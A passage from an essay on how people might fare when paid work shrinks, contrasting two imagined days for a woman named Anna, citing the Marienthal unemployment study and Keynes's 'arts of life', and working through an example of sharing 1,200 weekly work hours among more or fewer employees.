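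Apart from the phone, most of the second day could have happened in Marienthal. More money wouldn't improve it much. The first day is better mainly because other people have asked Anna to be somewhere or to make something, and because her neighbours don't look down on her for having no job. It also helps that she learned to swim and sing. Schools that saw their purpose as preparing children for jobs might drop both subjects just before people needed them most.

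Clubs and habits like these take years to build, and they would be much harder to start in a town where people had already lost hope. Keynes recommended "mild preparations" for the age of leisure, including experiments in what he called the arts of life. He also suggested sharing out whatever work remained. If a firm needs 1,200 hours of human work a week, it could employ 80 people for 15 hours each or 30 people for 40 hours each. Recruiting and training 80 people costs more, so most firms would choose the 30 unless a law or a union made them do otherwise, and the other 50 people would have no job.
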